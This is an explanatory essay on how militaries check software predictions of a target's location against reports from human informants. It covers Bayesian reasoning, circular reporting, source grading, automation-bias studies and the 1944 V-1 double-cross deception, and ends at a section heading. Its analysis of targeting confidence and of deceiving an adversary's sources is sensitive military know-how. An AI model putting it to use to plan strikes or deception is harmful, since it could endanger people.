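# Checking machine predictions against human sources in military targeting

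## Human sources, machine predictions and the check before a strike

Armed forces that plan to kill or capture a particular person have to forecast where that person will be. Software now does much of this forecasting, and intelligence services sometimes check its results with a human source, someone near the target who secretly reports to them. For example, a program might analyze six weeks of phone locations and street-camera footage and predict that a man will be in a certain building at nine tomorrow morning. An officer has to decide tonight whether the prediction is good enough to act on. The service can ask its source, the man's driver, who may say that nine is right, that the meeting has moved to noon, or that the man gave his phone to his brother on Sunday.

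A reply is a confirmation if it agrees with the prediction and a correction if it changes the predicted time, place or identity. Its value depends on the driver's honesty, access and most recent chance to observe. Services made checks of this kind during the Second World War, with much cruder machines. The best-known recent case is the strike that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in February 2026. Press accounts of that strike describe hacked cameras, algorithms and a CIA source.

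The U.S. Army's *Human Intelligence Collector Operations* (2006), a field manual for soldiers whose job is questioning people, defines human intelligence, or HUMINT, as information that a trained collector gathers from people and their associated documents and media. That definition is wide enough to take in refugees, detainees and friendly troops. The sources who matter most before a strike are a small subset, those who report in secret. Technical intelligence is information from devices: intercepted signals, phone locations, cameras, satellite and drone images. (American soldiers also use the phrase for the study of captured weapons and equipment, which is a different trade.)

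### Four questions in one prediction

Before acting on a claim that someone will be "in the building at nine," the officer needs answers to four questions: whether this is the right person, whether that person is a lawful target, whether the person will be there at that time, and who else will be there. A good answer to one does little to answer the others, so a missile can hit the right man while he is with his children, or the right building an hour after he left it.

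Phone data identify a handset or a SIM card, the chip that ties a phone to a subscriber. Face recognition can identify the person more directly if the camera has a clear view and there is a good reference picture. The driver sees the man every day and can identify him at a glance, but an informant who knows only a name might confuse him with another man who shares it.

Whether the man is a lawful target depends on his role and conduct. Call records are good evidence that he talks to fighters, but they reveal little about what is said. A colleague can tell whether he is the commander, the commander's accountant or the commander's cousin.

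Devices are better at showing where someone is now than where he intends to go. The U.S. Army lists enemy intentions among the details that human intelligence (HUMINT) can supply and other means cannot. If a man cancels a meeting by telling his driver in the car, no intercept will contain the change. But the driver knows only what he heard in their last conversation, while a phone location may be a minute old. So the driver is probably the better source the night before the meeting, and a camera across the street is probably better five minutes before it.

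Overhead images can show how many people cross a courtyard and how many cars are parked outside it, but they show much less about who else is inside the building. The Army also lists building interiors among the things that may need a human source. Someone in the household would know that the man's sister arrived on Friday with three children. But the service has to ask, and a source who wants the strike to go ahead has a reason not to mention the children.

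All four answers also go out of date. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 3370.01B* (2016), the American standard for preparing targets, describes the work on each target as continuous and "not a static, one-time event". A target counts as fully developed when there is enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements for attacking it. The definition gives no percentage, so how much is enough remains a matter of judgment.

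### How software arrives at a prediction

Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, made with the AI Now Institute, follows a fictional strike on a 30-year-old called Christo from the first alert onwards. The armies are also invented, but Airwars states that the technology is in use in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran. The story is meant to show how errors accumulate, so it is a better guide to the techniques than to how often they fail.

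The first step links a device to a name. An army has drawn an electronic boundary around a disused community centre and logs every phone that crosses it. One phone sends a text that software translates as containing the words "launching soon", and telecom registration records tie the SIM card to Christo. The typical error at this step is to assume that the registered owner is holding the phone, when it may be with a brother, a buyer or a thief.

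Wikipedia's *Pattern-of-life analysis* describes the method as documenting a person's habits and using the data to predict future actions or pick out unusual ones. The output is either a place and time with a probability attached, or an alert that something has departed from routine. The simplest way to estimate the probability is to count. If the man in the opening example came to the building on nine of the last ten Tuesdays, a first estimate of the chance that he comes next Tuesday is 90 percent. This assumes that next Tuesday will be like the previous ten, which is a poor assumption once a war has started or the man suspects surveillance. For alerts, according to Airwars, the algorithms can have difficulty distinguishing a threat from ordinary variation, and the trucks at the community centre might be an example.

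Social network analysis maps people as points and their calls, messages or online connections as lines, then estimates from the map who belongs to an organisation and who matters in it. Christo made six calls to members of the opposing army in two weeks, and they account for about 30 percent of his Facebook connections. A soldier could have these contacts, but so could a soldier's brother or a mechanic in a garrison town, and false positives of this sort are the method's usual failure.

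Many systems condense such evidence into a score. To build such a system, people first label past subjects as members or non-members of the organisation. An algorithm finds the mix of features that best separates the two groups, and the software applies that mix to everyone else. Lavender, an Israeli military system, is the best-known case. *Stop Saying "AI" (2026)*, a paper on military decision-support software, lists call patterns, messaging metadata, social media connections and frequent changes of residence among Lavender's inputs. In *Expedient or Reckless?*, the war crimes researcher Elliott describes Lavender as supervised classification and points out that its value depends on the attributes people choose. If the attributes were only "fighting age", "male" and "connected to somebody in Hamas's political, military or administrative apparatus", an analyst would learn very little from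 a match about whether the person may be attacked.

In the story, Christo scores seven out of ten, the threshold for classing him as an enemy. This would mean a 70 percent chance that he is a fighter only if someone had checked earlier cases and found that about 70 percent of people who scored seven were fighters. The score also bears only on his status, not his location, so even a man who scores ten could be in another city at nine o'clock.

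Image recognition systems also output an object class, a track across the ground and sometimes a threat level. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) describes an invented scenario in which an officer uses such a system to guard a camp. While the people on screen are far off, the display indicates that more information is needed. When the system detects weapons and a vehicle turns towards the camp, the threat level rises, and the officer can see a confidence figure and the features behind it. Errors come from settings and lighting that the software handles badly, and from labels that go beyond what the image shows. In the Airwars story, software classes four people loading boxes as "military-aged males" based on their size and gait.

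Finally, some software merges the streams, such as the American Maven Smart System, built by Palantir. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* (2026), from RUSI, a London defence institute, describes Maven as a platform that gathers many sources of data on one screen and offers tools for tracking people and objects, matching weapons to targets and estimating collateral damage. RUSI stresses that Maven does not take in raw data and put out an approved target. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that with Maven, 20 people in an American corps did the targeting work that took 2,000 in 2003.

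Merging data can hide where a piece of information came from, which can weaken the check with a human source. Elliott describes a companion Israeli system, Gospel, which suggests buildings, and supposes that its inputs might include satellite images, phone data and reports from the handlers of secret informants. If the driver told his handler last month that the man uses this building, and that report went into the merged record, tomorrow's prediction would rest partly on the driver's report, and asking him to confirm it would add little. This is circular reporting, in which people receive the same information by several routes and count it as several sources. A confirmation adds confidence only if it is at least partly independent, meaning that an error in the prediction does not make the same error in the report more likely. How much it adds depends on how often the source would report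 the same thing if the prediction were false.

The person reading the screen can also make errors. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to distrust the machine too soon. Christo's analyst runs out of time after three minutes and confirms the score with part of the evidence unread. It is hard to establish how often real officers behave like this. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) notes that there is little behavioural research on automation bias in military settings. The paper compares the U.S. Military Academy with the general public on a hypothetical target identification task, with advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst.

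### Who the human sources are

An inside source, such as the driver, has direct access to the target or to the target's staff, guards or family. Inside sources can learn about plans, and the service can ask them follow-up questions, so they are the natural check on a prediction about tomorrow. There are few of them, and every contact puts them in danger.

An occasional informant, such as a neighbour who notices new guards or a shopkeeper who recognises a face, sees something once or now and then. The informant may accurately report what was visible but be no help in working out what it meant. Money or a grudge can also influence the report. The U.S. Army tells its collectors to be suspicious when a source reports exactly what is needed to earn a promised reward, or when a member of one group accuses a rival group, but adds that such information may still be true.

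Prisoners can identify people, explain who commands whom and describe the inside of a house. Their direct knowledge ends on the day of capture, so they are a weak source on what will happen at a specific time, such as nine o'clock tomorrow. They range from fully cooperative to openly hostile.

A partner service is a foreign agency that passes on what its own sources report. The receiving side often cannot question the source, so it has to rely on the partner's description. *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'* (Drogin and Goetz, 2005) describes the standard cautionary example. Curveball was the code name of an Iraqi defector who reported to German intelligence, and his claims about biological weapons became part of the American case for invading Iraq. Five senior German officials told the reporters that they had warned the Americans that Curveball never claimed to have made such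 weapons or to have seen anyone else make them. By their account, his claims were passed on without these caveats.

Any of these people may also be lying, or may be a double agent, who appears to work for one service while its enemy controls what he reports.

### From the source to the commander

Suppose that on Monday afternoon the man tells his driver that he will probably visit his cousin at nine the next day, unless the rain keeps up. The driver has to wait until contact is safe to report this. The Army's manual lists this delay among the standing limits of HUMINT, because services have to find and assess sources and then need time and coordination to reach them.

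That night the driver talks to his handler, the officer who manages him. If they need an interpreter, the conversation takes at least twice as long and a third person can misunderstand it. According to the manual, if the handler relies on memory, details drop out and what remains becomes more general. Written notes keep more but interrupt the conversation, and sources tend to shorten their answers when they have to wait for someone to write. The handler should also record whether the driver heard the plan himself or got it from the cook, and when, because hearsay can be worth reporting but an analyst needs to know that it is hearsay.

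In the Army's system, the report then goes to a team leader for review, then to a management team that supervises several groups of collectors, then to an operations cell, and finally to a staff office that releases it to analysts and units. Each level can send questions back, which improves the report but takes time. Urgent matters can go in a short standard message sent to several recipients at once, and under the manual anything that supports targeting should move by the fastest means possible. Urgent text from a full report can also go straight to affected units, but only with the label "unevaluated information, not finally evaluated intelligence". A report needed for a strike the next morning therefore takes these faster routes, where it gets the least scrutiny.

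Detail goes missing in small steps, even when nobody lies. The driver said "probably" and "unless the rain keeps up". The handler writes that the target intends to visit his cousin at nine. The analyst, who is comparing the report with a machine prediction, writes that HUMINT places the target at the house at nine. The commander sees a slide with the word "confirmed".

Doubts about a source can also disappear as a report moves up the chain of command. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'* (2005) draws on the report of a commission that investigated the Iraq intelligence failure. One CIA officer recalled warning the agency's deputy director that the source, Curveball, might be a fabricator. Another described warning the director, George Tenet, against relying on Curveball in a telephone call around midnight, hours before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented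 the case for war at the United Nations. The officer said Tenet answered that he was "exhausted". Tenet and the deputy director told the commission that they did not recall the warnings.

The wording of the question also matters. The most obvious question for the driver, "Will he be at the building at nine?", is a leading one that invites a yes or no. The U.S. Army generally advises collectors to avoid such questions because they make lying easier, and because a source who is frightened or hoping for a reward tends to give the answer the questioner seems to want. It allows them for verifying specific facts, which is what checking a prediction involves. An open question, such as "What is he doing tomorrow?", reveals less to the source and makes an answer that agrees with the prediction stronger evidence, but it may not bring out the detail the officer needs.

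### The source rating

Services attach a two-part grade, such as B2, to a report's text to show how much they trust it. This grade is often called the Admiralty code. The letter grades the source and the number grades the report. The Army's version is as follows.

| Letter | The source | Number | The report |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reliable: no doubts, and a record of complete reliability | 1 | Confirmed: independent sources agree, and it is logical and consistent |
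| B | Usually reliable: minor doubts, mostly valid reports so far | 2 | Probably true: unconfirmed, but logical and consistent with other information |
| C | Fairly reliable: some doubt, some valid reports so far | 3 | Possibly true: unconfirmed, reasonably logical, agrees with some other information |
| D | Not usually reliable: significant doubt, some valid reports so far | 4 | Doubtfully true: unconfirmed, possible but not logical, nothing to compare it with |
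| E | Unreliable: a history of invalid information | 5 | Improbable: unconfirmed, illogical, and other information contradicts it |
| F | No basis for a judgment | 6 | No basis for a judgment |

An F means that the source has no reporting history, so even an excellent inside source starts as an F. A 6 usually means that the information is completely new. Neither is the lowest grade on its scale. The boundaries between other grades are vague. C and D describe the same track record and differ only in how much doubt the grader feels. Studies of how people use the grades have tested whether two graders would agree.

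The number raises its own problem when the "other information" is a machine prediction. If the driver agrees that the man will be there at nine, the report is logical and consistent, so it gets at least a 2, and an analyst who treats the prediction as an independent source may give it a 1. If the driver says noon, the report is just as logical but contradicts the prediction, and no grade quite fits. Grades 2 and 3 require agreement with other information, and 5 is for reports that are both illogical and contradicted, so the analyst might settle on 6. A confirmation therefore tends to get a better grade than a correction, even from the same driver on the same night, although the correction may be the report that should stop the strike.

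### Where public knowledge comes from

Manuals like the Army's describe how the system should work, but accounts of how it works in practice come mostly from anonymous officials and inquiries, and both give a distorted view of it.

Officials who talk about a recent operation usually have an interest in the story. They may want credit for their agency or blame for another. They may also have operational reasons. Praising the cameras can protect a human source who is still in place, and hinting at a traitor can set the enemy's guards against one another. Outsiders can rarely tell which motive applies. Officials who leak out of unease also have an interest, though a different one. *Stop Saying "AI"* notes that public knowledge of Lavender comes mainly from reporters who interviewed Israeli intelligence analysts. The Israeli military rejects the analysts' account and says Lavender is a database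 for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it may attack. Elliott thinks the two accounts are partly compatible because the military describes the system's design and the analysts describe its use. Cox, a former military lawyer, replied below the article that unnamed sources may or may not be unbiased and well informed, and that scholars should treat such coverage with extreme caution. That seems right, and it applies equally to anonymous officials who describe a success.

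Inquiries are better evidence, because investigators can read files and compel or persuade people to give their names. But governments set them up after disasters, so the detailed record covers failures such as Curveball, while successes reach the public through press briefings. Recent operations may have neither. RUSI concluded in 2026 that the degree of human oversight over the AI-assisted functions in the Iran strikes remained unclear. The largest gap in the record is probably the strikes that did not happen. When a driver says that the children are in the house and a commander calls the aircraft back, the check has worked, but there is usually no inquiry and nobody with a reason to brief a reporter.

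## How much a second source adds

Suppose the software gives a 70 percent chance that the man will be in the building at nine, and the driver says yes, he will. How far this should raise the officer's confidence depends on how often the driver says yes when the man is going to be there, and on how often he says it when the man is not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, combines the two. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

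new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the driver's answer if the prediction is true, divided by its probability if the prediction is false. Suppose he answers "present" 85 percent of the time when that is true and 15 percent when it is false. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) A yes then has a likelihood ratio of 85/15, or about 5.7. The software's 70 percent is equivalent to odds of 70 to 30, or about 2.3. Multiplying the odds by the ratio gives about 13 to 1, or a probability of 93 percent. A no has a ratio of 15/85, or about 0.18, and lowers the probability from 70 percent to about 29 percent.

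Counting cases gives the same result. Out of 1,000 predictions like this one, the man turns up in 700 cases, and the driver says yes in 595 of them. The man stays away in the other 300, and the driver still says yes in 45. The driver therefore says yes 640 times, and 595 of those answers, or 93 percent, are right. In the remaining 45 cases, the officer has a prediction and a confirmation, but the man is not there.

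A no lowers the estimate by 41 points, while a yes raises it by only 23. Which answer matters depends on what the officer would have done without asking. If he would have gone ahead at 70 percent, a yes doesn't change his decision, and the question was worth asking only if he is prepared to call off the strike after a no. If he needs 90 percent, only a yes can raise the estimate enough, which also gives him a reason to hope for one.

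The result is only as reliable as the 70 percent estimate it starts from. If the program is overconfident and the man actually turns up in only 40 percent of such cases, the same yes from the driver raises the chance to 79 percent.

### When a yes is worth less

The 93 percent figure applies when the driver is honest and has recent knowledge of his own. The table shows how it changes when one of those conditions fails.

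| The driver | Says yes if the man will be there | Says yes if he will not | Likelihood ratio of a yes | Chance after a yes | Chance after a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, with fresh knowledge of his own | 85% | 15% | 5.7 | 93% | 29% |
| Repeats the schedule the software used | 100% | 100% | 1 | 70% | He never says no |
| Eager to please | 85% | 60% | 1.4 | 77% | 47% |
| Under enemy control, with a chance of 10% | 86.5% | 23.5% | 3.7 | 90% | 29% |
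| Honest, but his knowledge is six hours old | 74.5% | 39.5% | 1.9 | 81% | 50% |

Suppose the software took the man's schedule from his hacked calendar, and the driver reads the same calendar every morning. If the man skips a meeting without deleting it, both are wrong. Even if the driver is honest, he would say yes whether or not the man was coming, so the ratio is 1 and the officer's estimate stays at 70 percent.

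An eager driver may want the reward, or may have worked out which answer pleases his handler. He still says yes 85 percent of the time when the man is coming, but he also says yes 60 percent of the time when the man isn't, so a yes raises the chance that the man is coming to only 77 percent.

His track record might not reveal this. If a man comes on nine Tuesdays out of ten and a driver says yes every week, the driver is right 90 percent of the time. That would probably earn him a B for "usually reliable", but his yes has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. To find out how often he wrongly says yes, the service has to look at the Tuesdays when the man stayed away, and in ten weeks there was only one.

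Enemy control can do more harm than the table shows, because the table assumes that control has nothing to do with where the man is. On that assumption, a 10 percent chance that the enemy controls the driver and always has him say yes raises the false yeses from 15 to 23.5 percent and lowers the chance that the man is there after a yes from 93 to about 90 percent. But an enemy who wants the missile to hit the wrong house would use the driver when the man is away. If all of that 10 percent falls on days when the man is absent, a yes raises the chance to only 82 percent. The possibility of control also limits how much a yes can add. Even if the driver never made an honest mistake, a 10 percent chance of control unrelated to the man's movements would keep the likelihood ratio of a yes at or below 10, so a yes could not raise a 70 percent chance above 96 percent. A no keeps its full value in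 this example, because a controlled driver never says no. Real double agents, such as those in the London and Afghanistan cases discussed later, had more varied instructions.

### How a report ages

The driver's knowledge dates from his last conversation with the man, who may have changed his mind since. As a simple model, suppose that half of the man's plans change within six hours, and that once a plan has changed, the driver's information is useless and the officer is back to the software's 70 percent. If the driver said yes, the probability that the prediction is right falls from 93 percent to 81 percent after six hours, 76 percent after twelve and 71 percent after a day. If he said no, it rises from 29 percent to 50 percent after six hours and 60 percent after twelve.

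A driver who heard the plan at nine in the evening adds six points to the prediction at nine the next morning, compared with 23 if he had just heard it. The information's age is measured from when he heard the plan, not from when his handler filed the report. If the Army's required reviews take all night, the report may reach the officer at eight with a recent timestamp even though it has lost most of its value.

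The six-hour figure is invented, and in practice it would differ from one fact to another. The layout of the house may stay the same for years and the guards' shifts for weeks, while the list of people asleep upstairs can change in an evening. A hunted man also changes his plans more often than he did in peacetime, so a service that measured his habits before a war would overrate old reports once the war began. The model is probably too optimistic in keeping the software's 70 percent constant, because a prediction based on the man's routine also becomes less reliable if he has started to break that routine.

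### Independence and circular reporting

Suppose the analyst receives three reports that place the man in the building at nine. One comes from the driver, one from a partner service that will not identify its source, and one from an intercepted call in which the cook mentions the visit. If each report had a likelihood ratio of 5.7 and the three were independent, the analyst could multiply the ratios, and the chance would be 99.8 percent.

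But perhaps the driver told the cook, and also told a cousin who informs for the partner service. Then there is only one observation, and the right answer is still 93 percent. This is called circular reporting, and it is hard to spot because services disguise their sources to protect them. The driver can then look like several people, and the analyst may be unable to see that the partner's informant got the story from him.

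A machine prediction can lose its independence from a human source in much the same way, for example through how the handler questions the source. A leading question reveals what the service expects and makes the driver more likely to say yes when the true answer is no.

Suppose the handler instead asks an open question about the man's plans. The driver names the building and the hour 60 percent of the time if the prediction is right, and 3 percent of the time if it is wrong, because there are so many other answers he could give. The likelihood ratio is 20, so an unprompted match raises the probability that the prediction is right from 70 percent to 98 percent. However, the driver will fail to mention the building in 40 percent of the cases where the prediction is right.

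Shared data can also make a source more likely to agree with the software. Human reports enter the merged record, and they may also have shaped the software itself. If informants supplied the labels from which a program learned what a commander looks like, it has learned their mistakes and grudges too, and an informant from the same circle will tend to agree with it. The same can happen with a location. If the driver has long confused two flats in the building, and his old reports in the merged record account for half of the software's wrong predictions about this address, he will repeat the mistake when the handler asks him. His rate of false yeses then rises from 15 to about 58 percent, and his yes raises the probability from 70 percent to only 78, almost as small an increase as the eager driver's yes provides.

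The remedy is to rerun the prediction without the driver's reports, or to ask him about something that isn't in the software's data. Both options require a record of where each piece of data came from.

Separate channels do not guarantee independence either. If the man tells his staff that he will be in the building, leaves his phone there and spends the night elsewhere, the software and the driver will both be wrong because of what he did, even though neither has had contact with the other.

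### What officers do with a source rating

In practice the officer gets a grade such as B2, not an 85 and a 15. The U.S. Army began to study these grades in the 1960s, when it was building a computer system that rejected any message without one. For the main field study, published in 1968, Baker, McKendry and Mace examined every message that two divisions filed during seven days of an exercise. The intelligence section's spot reports came mostly from troops in contact with the enemy and from patrols. Ringel, Baker and colleagues (1969) report in *Human Factors Research in Command Information Processing Systems* that three-quarters of the spot reports carried the same rating. Reports written on plain paper instead of the standard form lacked the required ratings.

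A later Army study, Samet's *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (1975), reports that B2 made up 74 percent of all the ratings, and that 87 percent paired a letter with the number of the same rank, such as A1 or C3. When about three in four reports receive the same grade, it can do little to help an officer decide which confirmation to trust. In follow-up work, officers on an intelligence course disagreed with their school's answers on about 15 percent of the letters and 49 percent of the numbers. A flow chart of yes-or-no questions did not improve their ratings, and Ringel and colleagues concluded that an intelligence officer did not have time to use such a scheme.

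These reports came from an exercise, and an intelligence service that keeps a file on its driver can grade him more carefully than a staff can grade a passing patrol. But time is likely to be just as short before a strike.

Samet asked 37 Army captains, near the end of a career course for intelligence officers, how likely a report was to be true given its grade. For a "completely reliable" source with no other information, their answers ran from 65 to 99 percent. In the running example, a driver who is right 65 percent of the time in both directions raises the probability from 70 percent to 81, and one who is right 99 percent of the time raises it above 99. Two captains could reach these different results from the same grade on the same report. The real spread may be wider, because Samet had already dropped 12 officers whose answers were incoherent.

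The captains also gave the number much more weight than the letter. A one-step drop in the number lowered their estimates about as much as a two-step drop in the letter. When Samet had them choose one report from each pair of conflicting reports, they picked the one with the better number 72 percent of the time in one session and 78 percent in another two weeks later.

When a driver is asked to check a machine prediction, the driver's yes can be graded 1 simply because it matches the software. If the officer then treats the report and the prediction as separate evidence, the prediction counts twice. Counting the 70 percent twice raises the result from the correct 93 percent to 97. Samet suggested replacing the grade with a single figure for the likelihood that a report is true, based on all available information. That would fix the vague wording but not the double counting, because "all available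 information" would include the prediction, and an officer who already has the prediction needs to know what the driver adds to it.

Recent work only partly supports Samet on the weight of the number. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) had 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts, and 175 people without that background, rate combinations of letter and number on a scale from 0 to 100. The analysts thought confirmed information from an unreliable source (E1) was more likely to be accurate than improbable information from a reliable source (A5). They showed no clear preference when the letter and number conflicted less, as in A3 against C1. When asked how trustworthy the information was, they favoured the better source in every pair. A commander might therefore get different answers about information with the same grade, depending on whether they ask if it is true or if it can be trusted.

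Kelly and colleagues also revisited a 2023 experiment by Mandel, Irwin and two colleagues, in which analysts gave less stable answers when a grade's letter and number conflicted. When they scored stability differently, the effect disappeared, and the analysts' answers were least stable for grades whose letter and number agreed. It therefore looks doubtful that mixed grades are what confuses analysts. All of these analysts were judging codes with no report attached, so the study is good evidence of how analysts interpret the code but weaker evidence of how they would treat an actual report, such as a driver's account of a particular morning.

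### How people treat advice from a machine

Other experiments have tested the opposite risk, that people accept the machine's answer too readily. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest, with 9,000 people in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice, sometimes wrong, from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could change their answer. In a pattern like beginners' overconfidence, people who knew a little about AI trusted it too much, while those who knew more judged it better. The fieldwork dates from 2022 and few participants had any military role, so the study is now mainly useful as a baseline.

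Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 West Point cadets. *What is Human in Judgment?* compares the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier sample. In the easier rounds with AI advice, where a careful look at the picture gave the right answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of rounds and the civilians in 9.0 percent. Those percentages include rounds with correct advice. For rounds with wrong advice, the estimates are 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

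The cadets also gave more weight to a tested adviser. They changed their answer in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser had "undergone extensive testing" and in 4.6 percent when it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was a machine or a person made little difference. The cadets were roughly right to weigh a second source this way. The civilians hardly distinguished between a tested and an untested adviser.

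The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of the easier rounds, which it describes as algorithm aversion. This figure is hard to believe as it stands, because only about half of the rounds had correct advice, so people would have had to reject it about nine times in ten. The paper counts everyone who did not switch after correct advice, which seems to include people who already had the right answer.

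The more serious limitation for targeting is that the cadets could look at the wing again if they doubted the advice, while an officer who doubts a prediction about tomorrow morning can't check it by observation until then. The cadets were also students earning a small course bonus, with no commander waiting for an answer.

*Black Box Warfare*, an Israeli study published in July 2026, comes much closer to the real setting. Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross built a detailed replica of a working AI system for military targeting. According to the abstract, which the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) reprinted in *AI for Military Support*, two experiments using the replica with 2,015 Israeli military personnel found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary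 Battlefields*, adds that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from "human intelligence officers" than from the software. The phrase appears to mean people who work in intelligence, not handlers of secret sources. More detailed information removed this difference, and the team found no automation bias.

This is the best evidence so far against the common assumption that officers rubber-stamp the software's output, though Shereshevsky warns that it is a single study with clear limitations. It measures how willing people were to approve a strike, not whether they were right to be more wary of the software. An experiment also cannot easily reproduce the fatigue of a long shift or pressure from superiors to approve more targets.

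If the finding holds, officers who are readier to strike on a person's word than on a machine's may treat the driver's yes as permission and give it more weight than the 23 points it is worth at best in the running example. They might do this even when the driver has only repeated the software's own schedule. The Israeli experiments did not test whether officers respond this way.

Surveys of senior officers are weaker evidence of behaviour. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, presented officers at the U.S. Army and Naval War Colleges with varying descriptions of AI for strategic decisions and found that technical, operational and oversight considerations all affected their trust. The officers were reporting what they would trust, and strategic decisions are very different from predicting whether a man will be in a building at a given time.

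A medical study measured more directly what happens when experts check a machine. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered case questions first alone and then with help from an AI model, giving 736 pairs of answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent, and helpful changes outnumbered harmful ones by nearly five to one, which implies that physicians changed a right answer to a wrong one with the AI's help in about 3 percent of cases. Answers also tended to be correct more often when the physicians judged that a source cited by the AI supported the answer.

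The physicians could open and read those sources, but an officer usually can't question the driver. None of these experiments gave participants both a machine's prediction and a human source's report on it, so evidence of how officers combine the two can come only from real operations, starting with cases in which the machines were much simpler.

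## London, 1944: agents' reports preferred to correct instruments

In the summer of 1944 a German regiment in northern France was firing flying bombs at London and needed to know where they landed. Radio transmitters in a few of the bombs correctly indicated that they were falling short. German spies in Britain, who were controlled by British intelligence, reported that the bombs were flying too far. A note on a captured German map shows that someone on the German side compared the transmitter results with the spies' reports and believed the spies.

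### Firing at a city out of sight

The V-1 flying bomb was a small pilotless jet aircraft with a warhead of about 850 kilograms. An autopilot held a course set before launch, and a counter put the bomb into a dive after a set distance. The launch crew could not control it after launch, so they could improve their aim only by finding out where earlier bombs had fallen and changing the settings for later ones.

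Colonel Wachtel's Flakregiment 155 (W) launched the flying bombs. *The Flying Bomb* (Collier, 1957), a chapter of the official history of Britain's home defence, describes a poor start. The regiment launched ten bombs on 13 June, and four reached England. It began again on the night of 15 June and had launched 244 at London by noon the next day. Seventy-three reached Greater London, and more than two-thirds of those fell south of the Thames. The ramps were south-east of the city, so bombs that fell short usually landed in south-east London and those that flew too far usually landed in the north-west.

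*The V1 (Flying Bomb) attack on London (1944–1945)* (Evans and Delaney, 2018) reconstructs the bombardment from British wartime records. Of 10,386 V-1s launched at Britain up to March 1945, 2,420 hit the London region. From late June to the end of August, their average point of impact was in Dulwich, 5.6 kilometres south of Tower Bridge, which most histories give as the aiming point. Only half of the bombs that reached the region fell within 12.5 kilometres of the bridge. With so much scatter, the regiment could not judge from a few reports whether its range was right. It needed many reports, with an unbiased average.

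The British press was censored, and German aircraft took no photographs of London between January 1941 and 10 September 1944, so the Germans had to rely on radio transmitters and spies to learn where their bombs fell. Only a small number of bombs carried a transmitter. Ground stations could take bearings on its signal and estimate the point of impact from where the bearings crossed when the signal stopped. MI5, the British security service, did not know that any of the bombs carried transmitters.

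### The spies

MI5 had caught or turned practically every German agent in Britain and was using them to send false information back to Germany. The Twenty Committee, named for the Roman numeral XX, which is also a double cross, supervised this work. The main inside account is *The Double-Cross System* (Masterman, 1972), which the committee's chairman wrote for MI5 in 1945. The committee's first instructions, quoted by HistoryNet, included giving the agents enough true information to keep the Germans' trust. By 1944 the Germans could base that trust on years of partly true reports.

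The agent code-named Garbo appeared to run a large network. According to Telescoper's blog post *Doodlebug Summer* (2014), Garbo's German handlers asked him in mid-June to report where the bombs were landing. They valued him enough to have warned him the previous December that an attack on London was coming. Another agent, code-named Tate, was Wulf Schmidt, who had parachuted into England in 1940 and changed sides after learning that a captured friend had betrayed him.

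*Double cross*, a paper in the *Journal of Spatial Science*, describes the case of Rover, a Polish sailor whom the Germans had recruited from forced labour and who confessed to the British as soon as he could. The Germans did not answer his first messages, so he went back to the Polish Navy. When they did make contact, a British operator who could imitate his style of transmitting answered in his place. That operator fell ill and died, and a second substitute took over. Posing as Rover, he explained the gap by saying that a lorry had hit him in the blackout, and the Germans went on trusting Rover.

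### A false pattern made from real bombs

The plan was for the agents to distort the overall pattern of impacts while keeping many of the details true. Masterman wrote that if a bomb hit St Paul's Cathedral, it would be useless to report that it had hit a cinema in Islington, because the truth would soon reach Germany. Instead, the agents exaggerated the number of bombs that fell in the north and west, and kept quiet when they could about those in the south and east. Anyone who averaged their reports would conclude that the bombs were flying too far and would shorten the range, although most were already falling two or three miles short of Trafalgar Square.

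R. V. Jones, a physicist who worked in British scientific intelligence, described a more elaborate version in his memoir *Most Secret War* (1978), which *Double cross* quotes at length. Jones expected the Germans to check the agents' reports against aerial photographs, which would show where a bomb had landed but not when. He also knew from experience that agents usually got the place of an incident roughly right but often got the time wrong, so a wrong time would not look suspicious. He proposed reporting the true location of a bomb that had flown unusually far, together with the time of a different bomb that had fallen short.

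Suppose one bomb hits Dulwich at 10.05 and another hits Willesden, about nine miles to the north-west, at 10.40. The agent reports an explosion in Willesden at 10.05. The flight from France took a little over 20 minutes, so a German officer with a launch log would match the report to a bomb launched at about 9.43. He would conclude that this bomb had reached Willesden, when it had hit Dulwich. If he then obtained a photograph, it would show real damage in Willesden.

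Masterman remembered the method differently. In his account, the V-1 deception relied on location, because the Germans probably could not match reported times to particular bombs, and the trick with times belonged to the later campaign against the V-2 rocket. They also disagree about who deserves the credit. Jones wrote that the idea came to him "in a flash", while Masterman credits both the policy and its details to the Home Defence Executive, a committee that organised civil and military defence. Jones was writing more than thirty years later, but Masterman may not have known where every idea began, because his committee only supplied the channels.

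The Germans also had sources the British did not control. At one stage London's evening papers printed maps of the bombs that had fallen in various boroughs, which could have exposed the agents. Another such source, Ostro, sent reports that were almost entirely false, but the Germans believed him. The British plotted the impacts Ostro had reported, calculated their average, and had their own agents send whatever reports would bring the combined average to where they wanted it. Agents who wrote letters also backed up agents who used radio. The Germans probably saw this as agreement among many observers, but the reports came from one British office and Ostro.

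### The objection from ministers

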